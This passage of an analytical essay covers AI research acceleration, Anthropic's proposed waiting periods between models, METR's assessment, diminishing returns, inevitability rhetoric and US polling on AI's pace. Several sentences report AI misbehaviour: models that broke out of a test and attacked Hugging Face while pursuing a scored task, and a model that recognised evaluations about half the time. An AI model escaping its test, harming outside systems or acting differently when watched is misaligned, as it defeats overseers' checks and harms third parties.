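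The effect on a runaway is much larger. Suppose that the first model takes half a year to build its successor, and that each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, infinitely many generations fit into one year. The table counts the new models finished if all work on the next model stops during each wait:

| Waiting period | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
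| None | infinite | infinite |
| 14 days | 3 | 27 |
| 60 days | 2 | 7 |
| 90 days | 2 | 5 |

This policy applies Toby Ord's point about minimum cycle times. Work would continue with older models, so progress would be faster than the table shows, but each new model's contribution would still be delayed and capability would stay finite at every date. The length of the wait matters at least as much as the principle. In the table, a 14-day wait still allows about 26 generations a year, and no team of outside evaluators could examine a new kind of machine every two weeks. A 90-day wait would give them more than six times as long for each.

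The exemption that lets Anthropic's researchers use a new model for safety and security work from the first day is another weak point. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself draws the line between that work and work on capabilities. The two often overlap. For example, a better way of training models to follow instructions makes them both safer and more useful, including for building other models.

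Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from data, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says the company wants better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model, and that no incident caused the delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial". According to Parekh, Amodei says that the leading American companies usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is about an eighth of a twelve-month lead and a quarter of a six-month one. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with over 100 more following, and has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters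 against misuse.

### Who gains from the delay

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay presented a training delay as a safety measure. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot check that a delay took place, because they never saw the original training date and will not see the new one. The company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed the same delay, of more than a month, as a risk to investors. The shares rose by about 7% on the day the essay came out, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

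Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. This is consistent with a real sacrifice, but the company also benefits from the measures because it sells itself partly on being careful. It also kept selling new products, releasing one model ten days after the first essay and two more on 9 November.

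The commercial argument applies more strongly to a law that binds everybody. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all frontier companies slow down together, the leaders keep their lead. He has proposed exempting companies far from the frontier, which answers the complaint that rules would crush small rivals. But a challenger that got close would face the same limits as the leaders while still behind them. The leaders' commercial interest doesn't make the danger less real, but it is a good reason for governments to set the rules and for someone other than the companies to check compliance.

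### METR's measurement

Amodei's first reason for slowing down rested on a claim about his own company that outsiders could not check on their own. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun checking it before he published. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The company gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, staffing and training methods, internal surveys, and about fifteen interviews.

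METR's main measure is an index that combines each model's scores on many tests into one number. The index rose fairly steadily before October 2025. Since then it has risen about 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup.

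Their tentative guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. If the old pace is 1 and the new one 2, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. Employees guessed much higher in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's speed-up can differ from the company's.

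Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index also favours tasks whose answers a computer can verify, and models may improve faster at these than at vaguer work. METR lists these problems itself and adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. There are also errors in the other direction, as some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated gains in real use.

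Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. The second reason is serious, since publishing methods for acceleration would defeat the purpose of pacing. But, as METR acknowledges, the public now has to trust it on the questions that matter most.

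METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, which helps its credibility, though they give it access and free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. That report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called it plausible that the company had already exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

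Unreleased models show that AI progress has accelerated, but outsiders could hardly have seen this. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. He supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

### Diminishing returns and φ

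A doubled pace is the start of an intelligence explosion only if the pace keeps rising, and sceptics have long doubted that it would. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than the intelligence of the designer, so each generation of machines would take longer to produce the next. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also cited diminishing returns as an argument against a runaway. If the sceptics are right, φ in the growth equation dW/dt = aW^φ is below 1, and the percentage growth rate falls as W rises.

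It helps to split φ into two parts. Let W be the quality of AI technology, and suppose that

dW/dt = aW^p × R, with R proportional to W^q

R is effective research effort. The exponent p describes how much existing technology helps or hinders the next advance when effort stays the same, and q describes how strongly better AI increases effort. Substituting one equation into the other gives φ = p + q. Naam's argument is about p, while the case for an explosion is mostly about q, since q was zero until AI recently began doing research.

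Computer chips give a rough estimate of p. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, and Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind each doubling rose about 18-fold. For growth to have stayed exponential, W^(1 − p) must also have risen about 18-fold, which makes p about 0.8. At that value returns diminish, but a q just over 0.2 would still push φ above 1 and produce a finite-time singularity. AI software may be harder to improve than chips, which would make p lower.

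The value of q depends heavily on what research needs besides thinking. If research draws equally on thinking and experiments, and AI speeds up only the thinking, q is half as large as it would otherwise be. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, q falls to zero once there is more thinking than the experiments can use. Anthropic says that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. Kwa's model of what that extra code is worth divided his colleagues at METR. One reader commented that their team could now test product ideas much more quickly but found good ones about as often as before.

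METR began with the sceptics' expectation that a large acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power mean that other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably to produce one. After seeing the data, its researchers found no bottleneck in ideas, computing power, experiments or data that was likely to stop progress in the next twelve months. They were not confident about this, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Anthropic removed the analysis itself, among other things.

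The measured doubling is evidence against a φ well below 1, under which growth should have slowed, but it does not establish a φ above 1. If W had risen tenfold while its growth rate doubled, φ would be about 1.3, and if it had risen a hundredfold, 1.15. We can't tell from an index of test scores how much W rose. The doubling could also be a one-time rise in a, the constant that sets the overall pace, as companies learned to use AI in research. In that case φ would still be 1, and the growth rate would stay near its present level. If the sceptics are right about diminishing returns, the growth rate will drift back down, and if φ is above 1, it should rise noticeably again within a year or two.

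The speed limit could be adopted before anyone knows how quickly returns diminish. If they diminish quickly, each new model will speed up research only slightly, and a wait will delay its developer by a few days. The delay would be long only if new models sped up research greatly, which the sceptics think impossible. Postponing a training run causes the same delay whether or not the sceptics are right.

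### Using AI and handing over to it

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects that using AI to improve AI is not the same as losing control of it. Logically, he is right. Decades ago, programmers stopped reading the machine code their compilers produced, without losing control of their computers. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people rather than working independently, although there were signs that independent work would soon play a larger part.

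The dispute is about how many decisions people can delegate before they are in control only in name. Parekh describes three stages. In the first, people design the experiments, write the code and grade the results with some help. In the second, AI does most of this and people supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no person involved. He places the industry in the second stage. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, which supports his view. If engineers ship eight times as much code but read the same number of lines as before, the share they read falls to an eighth of what it was.

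People can safely skip reading a result when something else checks it. Nobody had to read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, because a computer checked every step. Programmers can likewise test a compiler's output without reading it. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a new model will pursue the aims its makers intended. A clearly defined score is not enough, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were working on a task that had one. Ball's distinction holds as long as the work handed over can be checked, so choosing what the next model should value, and judging whether it holds those values, should be the last decisions people hand over.

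Because the waiting period exempts safety work, the newest and least understood model may spend its first two weeks helping with the research meant to make such models trustworthy. Amodei considers AI systems among the best tools for defending against badly built AI, and Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding over 18,000 security flaws in the company's own systems. Models are well suited to this work because an engineer can confirm a reported flaw. A model's argument that a similar model is safe would be much harder to confirm.

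Even before the measured acceleration, researchers were uneasy about handing AI research over to AI systems. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the systems best at such work for internal use, out of public view. The interviewees split over whether regulators should set "red lines", but almost all favoured more transparency. They were hand-picked, so their answers cannot establish what the whole field thinks, but their expectation about secrecy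 has held up well.

### Objections to pacing

The economics blogger Noah Smith argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, there is little anyone can do about it. That would be true if anyone with a laptop could start one, but for now training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and governments know roughly who owns them. His objection gets stronger as the hardware requirement falls, which is a reason to make rules soon rather than skip them. An intelligence explosion also doesn't have to be quick. With a 90-day wait between generations, even the runaway in the table takes two years to produce five models.

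Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, complains that nobody has defined pacing. In July the word meant tools that governments might need one day. In September Amodei wrote that it did not mean halting training or technical progress, only taking adequate time over safety, a definition that any company could already claim to meet. Part 2 of his essay partly answers Leicht's complaint by giving a figure, 60 days, that a court could enforce. It is still unclear which models count as "significantly more capable". Amodei has praised an OpenAI metric based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This would give regulators a number, but later stages of training can make a model a much better researcher without making it better at predicting text. A rule that relied on perplexity alone would therefore miss some of the models it was meant for.

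Verification is the harder part of the definition. The companies admitted their evaluators voluntarily, whereas a bank supervisor can compel a bank to open its books. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but writes that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access promised, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that any requirement for risk reports could prevent an unwilling company from complying only on paper.

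The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes how Amodei combines pacing with limits on chip exports and stronger protection against the theft of models, so that a slower America keeps its lead over China. How much a waiting period would shorten that lead depends on how much each model speeds up research. Suppose America is nine months ahead and only its companies wait. If each model makes research 10% faster, a 90-day wait shortens the lead by about eight days a generation, and the lead would last for more than thirty generations. If each model doubles the speed of research, the wait shortens the lead by 45 days a generation, and the lead is gone after six. An American rule without a Chinese one is therefore tolerable at present rates of improvement but would become dangerous for America in an intelligence explosion, unless China also feared the explosion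 enough to wait.

Amodei's position is least consistent on a pause. He calls one infeasible partly because authoritarian states would not join, yet his plan ends in coordination with those same states over the pace of AI development. A pause would probably be easier to verify than a 60-day wait. Inspectors could look for large training runs that should not exist, but to enforce the wait they would have to know what a company's staff were using each model for. Amodei's better objection is that a pause would give up the benefits of AI. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. His answer would separate the claim that a pause cannot happen from the claim that it should not.

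Support for pacing has also come from the accelerationist side, notably from the writer Venkatesh Rao. Somebody who wants as much technology as possible by 2050 can reasonably accept slower progress in 2027, because an accident could set technology back far longer than a rule would. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities did not start building any new reactors for more than thirty years. Rising costs had already nearly ended new orders, so the accident was only partly to blame, but it gave opponents an argument that the industry never fully answered. Compared with that delay, a wait of 60 to 90 days per model is fairly easy for an accelerationist to accept, provided that the wait makes an accident less likely and that the people who impose it eventually allow the next model's release.

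## How the cases compare on pace, inevitability and choice

Some accelerationists support pacing, and Dario Amodei, who is sure that powerful AI is coming, wants to slow it down. So we can't infer what people want done about AI from their enthusiasm for progress or their belief that it will arrive. The table gives the main position in each of the eight cases. People can call a technology's arrival, date, form or maker inevitable, and they can respond by adapting to it, hastening it, steering it, slowing it or refusing it.

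| Case | What speeds up, and on what curve | What they treat as unavoidable | What they recommend, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky | Machine intelligence, in steps that keep getting shorter | Arrival | Steer: AI researchers |
| Kurzweil | Technology, above all computing, on a double exponential | Arrival, and very nearly the date | Steer with narrow rules: engineers and regulators |
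| Toffler, Blair, Schwab and Friedman | Change in general, on no defined curve | Arrival, except for Toffler | Adapt: workers, companies and governments |
| Land, Andreessen and e/acc | Capitalism, energy use and intelligence, through feedback loops without dates | Arrival, eventually | Hasten: founders, investors and engineers |
| Altman and Amodei, 2024–25 | AI and research, on a smooth exponential (Altman) or at ten times the old pace (Amodei) | Arrival, and roughly the date | Steer: AI companies. Adapt: everyone else |
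| Mechanize | Automation, on no defined curve | Arrival and broad form | Hasten: software engineers |
| American and Chinese officials | AI, as a race between countries | Arrival, and in America a Chinese maker if rules are heavy | Hasten: American companies. Steer: the Chinese state |
| Amodei and the pacing camp, 2026 | AI research, at about twice its earlier pace | Arrival, but not the date | Slow: governments and leading AI companies |

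Some people differ from their group's main position. Toffler wanted to slow some inventions, Schwab wanted to steer technological change, Land recommends almost nothing, and the young Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity quickly.

Every row of the table includes someone who treats the technology's arrival as settled, and nobody in the table recommends refusing to develop it, as critics such as Bill Joy do. Andreessen and Amodei agree that it will arrive, so their disagreement about whether to speed up or delay must come from elsewhere. They differ about what people could do with the extra time. Amodei thinks researchers could use a year or two to make AI much safer, while Andreessen thinks the same delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

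### What each account leaves people to decide

Blair, Schwab and Friedman could be vague about pace because their advice did not depend on it. Retraining workers is sensible whether productivity grows by 1% a year or 3%. Politicians who never say what is accelerating also make no forecast that could prove wrong. Officials who describe AI as a race are similarly vague about pace, because a race implies a winner but no particular speed.

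Vinge and Kurzweil needed curves to estimate when people would lose control of events, as they expected would happen at some point. Until then, researchers can still choose the aims and design of the first machines, but this enormous choice is open to few people. Accelerationists who think the direction of technology is fixed can try to influence only its speed, which they want to increase. The pacing camp agrees that people can change the speed, so it has to explain how they should set it.

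80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, explains why the pacing camp appeals to governments. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If AI did all of a rival's research, the same pause could put the company several months behind.

The group compares two kinds of rule. Under safety checkpoints, companies build as fast as they like until a model becomes, for example, extremely good at hacking. They must then show that they can control it before they make it more powerful. The delay lasts only as long as the problem does. But checkpoints depend on reliable tests, and evaluators of OpenAI's Astra model found that it could tell about half the time that they were testing it. A speed limit could instead cap the computing power used to train any one model. This requires no safety test, but engineers keep learning to do more with the same chips. If they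 doubled their efficiency every year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of eight times as much computing after three years.

### Fast change without inevitability

Kurzweil believes both that change is very fast and that nobody can prevent the Singularity. A person can hold either belief without the other. Nick Bostrom conjectures that continued research will eventually yield every important capability, which could be true even if progress were slow. The blogger wolajacy thinks AI is advancing quickly but that a pause could stop it for a long time. Williams and Srnicek held neither belief, since they thought capitalism was holding technology back and only politics could free it.

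People could slow AI, choose when superintelligence arrives, and still live through faster change than anyone in history. 80,000 Hours' *Inside the first AI-coordinated cyberattack on a real company* describes a scenario called "AI 2040: Plan A", in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment. The economy still roughly doubles every year. Ten such doublings would make it about a thousand times larger, which would take about 230 years at 3% annual growth. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans are in paid work.

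### Three manifestos and their actors

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev examined how much choice three camps think people have, using one text from each: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Andreessen's manifesto, and the 2022 research philosophy of DAIR, an institute concerned with AI's present harms. They read each text for its vision of the future, its picture of society, its view of science, and whether it treats the path of AI as fixed or open.

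The determinism found in these texts takes a different form in each. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments cooperate on an "off switch" for superintelligence. Andreessen rejects technological determinism but treats free markets and innovation as the only way to achieve prosperity. DAIR holds that people can refuse to build harmful technology, yet expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist.

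Two of these are forecasts of what will happen unless people act, and Andreessen's also depends on what governments do. By this standard, a doctor who warns that a patient will die without an operation would be a determinist, even though the doctor is urging a choice. It is more useful to compare whom each camp trusts to act. MIRI trusts governments acting together, Andreessen trusts entrepreneurs, and DAIR trusts marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev also reasonably worry about the mood these texts share, because ordinary measures such as inspections and liability look pointless if everything depends on one drastic step.

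They see the same determinism in law. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk categories in advance, which they think assumes that risks stay the same. They would prefer continuous monitoring and categories that change with experience. But the Act already lets the European Commission revise its list of high-risk uses, so the legislators evidently expected some of its classifications to need correcting. The study also does not establish how ideas get from manifestos into laws. Finding out would take interviews with the people who write them.

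### Who gains from the word "inevitable"

Other critics ask who benefits from claims of inevitability. Andrew Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, observes that people who long for general AI and people who dread it mostly agree that it is coming, as though it developed without human agendas. Davis thinks the story of the Singularity helps corporations claim final authority over social life, and that some executives' wish to escape death is behind it.

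In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". Forecasters have long put human-level AI five to 20 years away, which O'Sullivan considers conveniently near enough to justify huge investments and far enough away to postpone accountability. He concludes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean nobody can stop them.

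Executives have a financial interest in calling AI inevitable, but that does not make the claim false. Suppose that an executive would call AI inevitable 90% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it were not, because saying so helps to raise money either way. A listener who thought inevitability 50% likely should raise that to only about 53% on hearing the claim. The claim is very weak evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 50%.

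Davis's 2021 essay shows how relying on motives instead of evidence can go wrong. It called the Singularity "a possibility, not a probability" and said that existing systems had no understanding of language. Companies' motives have changed much less since then than their machines have, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

O'Sullivan goes further and argues that the fundamental question is who benefits from the belief in artificial general intelligence, not whether it is coming. But a government planning its pensions, or a worker deciding whether to retrain, needs to know whether it is coming. This argument also shares a weakness with Barkett's treatment of caveats, because it counts both warnings and boasts against the companies. Hundreds of the AI employees who signed the July statement on pacing did so anonymously, which would do little to make them indispensable.

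### Forecasts that help to come true

A better argument in the same essay is that talk of inevitability makes the forecast more likely to come true, whatever the motives behind it. Investors put in money because general AI seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments put off rules that might handicap their own companies. Other kinds of AI then lack funds and staff. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable. It describes a similar "lock-in", in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept.

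Moore's law is the clearest case of a forecast that helped to bring about what it predicted. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals and design software at the same time, and a supplier who is ready two years early has nobody to sell to. So from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what each kind of supplier had to achieve and by when. Gordon Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep to the predicted pace.

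Suppose a new chip needs five suppliers, each with an 80% chance of being ready on time. There is a 33% chance that all five will be ready. If a shared schedule raises each supplier's chance to 95%, the chance that all five will be ready rises to 77%.

The chip industry's schedule worked because the chips were physically possible, customers wanted them, and companies kept hiring more researchers. It could not keep clock speeds rising after the mid-2000s, and the last edition of the industry's international roadmap came out in 2016.

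Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore's Law* (2023) argues that belief in the law became a matter of identity and a political project in Silicon Valley, because people who think technology improves on schedule conclude that government is too slow to keep up. The history of the roadmap is evidence against that conclusion, since competing companies planned the schedule together and the American government paid about half the early costs of Sematech, the research consortium through which many of them cooperated.

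Effective accelerationists use the word "hyperstition" for their hope that spreading optimism about a future makes it more likely. Nick Land's circle at the University of Warwick coined the term in the 1990s for fictions that make themselves real. This hope fits badly with the effective accelerationist claim that the universe favours acceleration anyway, and if promoting speed can affect the outcome, so can promoting caution.

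Belief alone cannot make a technology work. In 1982 Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason, and the United States and Britain started programmes of their own, partly for fear of falling behind, but the machines they hoped for did not arrive. Forecasts influence where money and people go, so they can affect when a workable technology arrives, who builds it and which version gets funded. They can also prevent what they predict, as von Foerster hoped and as the pacing camp hopes now.

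### Does calling AI inevitable change support for rules?

An experiment could measure how describing advanced AI as inevitable affects public opinion. Researchers would show one group an article that calls advanced AI unstoppable, show another group the same article with those sentences rewritten to present its development as a series of human decisions, and ask both groups which rules they support. No such experiment has been found. Support for rules could rise or fall, since people who think AI is certain to come might see a ban as pointless but preparation as urgent.

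The nearest experiments changed other parts of the message. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, found that explaining how people choose AI's data, program it and interpret its results made readers less inclined to think that it runs without humans. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the surveys of 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Some participants read a short message and others read nothing, then all answered questions about their support for regulation and whether society could reduce bias in AI. None of the 18 messages in the first two rounds called AI inevitable.

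The institute also found that people worried less about AI taking over after reading that it is not conscious. That is not a sound reason to worry less, because when OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July, whether they were conscious made no difference to the effect on Hugging Face. Such a message can make people feel more in control than they are.

Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, tested an argument that often accompanies talk of inevitability, that regulation will slow a country's growth. They asked 3,500 people in each of five EU countries about six policies, such as giving trade unions more say over new technology at work. Some respondents read that the policy could protect vulnerable workers or small businesses, some read that it could harm the economy or consumers, and some read both. The warning about harm lowered support by more than the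 argument about protection raised it, and outweighed it when people read both. But only two of the six warnings mentioned falling behind other countries, so this is not a clean test of the argument that countries are in a technological race.

Good news about AI can have a similar effect. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental impact reduced support for regulating it.

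Many people who expect expert-level AI also want it regulated. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. It found that 75% thought somebody would build AI as capable as human experts, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Even with the least possible overlap between these groups, nearly half of respondents must hold both views. People who knew most about what AI could already do were more likely than those who knew least to expect expert-level AI (86% against 59%) and to want strong regulation. The survey cannot establish whether expecting such AI raises or lowers support for regulation, since knowledge may explain both.

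### What Americans think of the pace

Four American polls in 2026 found that most respondents thought AI was moving too fast. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) put the share at about 60% of registered voters in January, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) at 63% of adults in February, and YouGov (2026) at 71% in May. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a share of 64% in an October AP-NORC poll. No more than 8% of respondents in any of the polls thought AI was moving too slowly.

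These answers are poor evidence of how fast AI is actually moving. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in 2023 that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. The 2026 results are much the same, though AI became far more capable in between. In the January poll, 53% of voters said AI had not made much difference to them, so most were not judging its speed from upheaval in their own lives. Distrust may matter more, since 63% in the same poll had little confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

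Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on the pace of AI. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, AP-NORC found this view among about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown between the two polls, which might have influenced his supporters. The pollsters also asked different questions, which could explain the wider gap.

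CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down, that very few want to stop it, and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China does. Americans can have both a slowdown and a lead over China only if China also slows down or the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports on a December 2025 poll in which voters had to choose between careful development, which 8 in 10 preferred, and a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China, which 2 in 10 preferred. In October, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought so about competing with China.

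Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job, told reporters covering the October poll, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". One voter has about as little influence over the pace of AI as one engineer. Large numbers of voters could do much more, but few of those polled thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, so people who want a slower pace have no obvious party to vote for.
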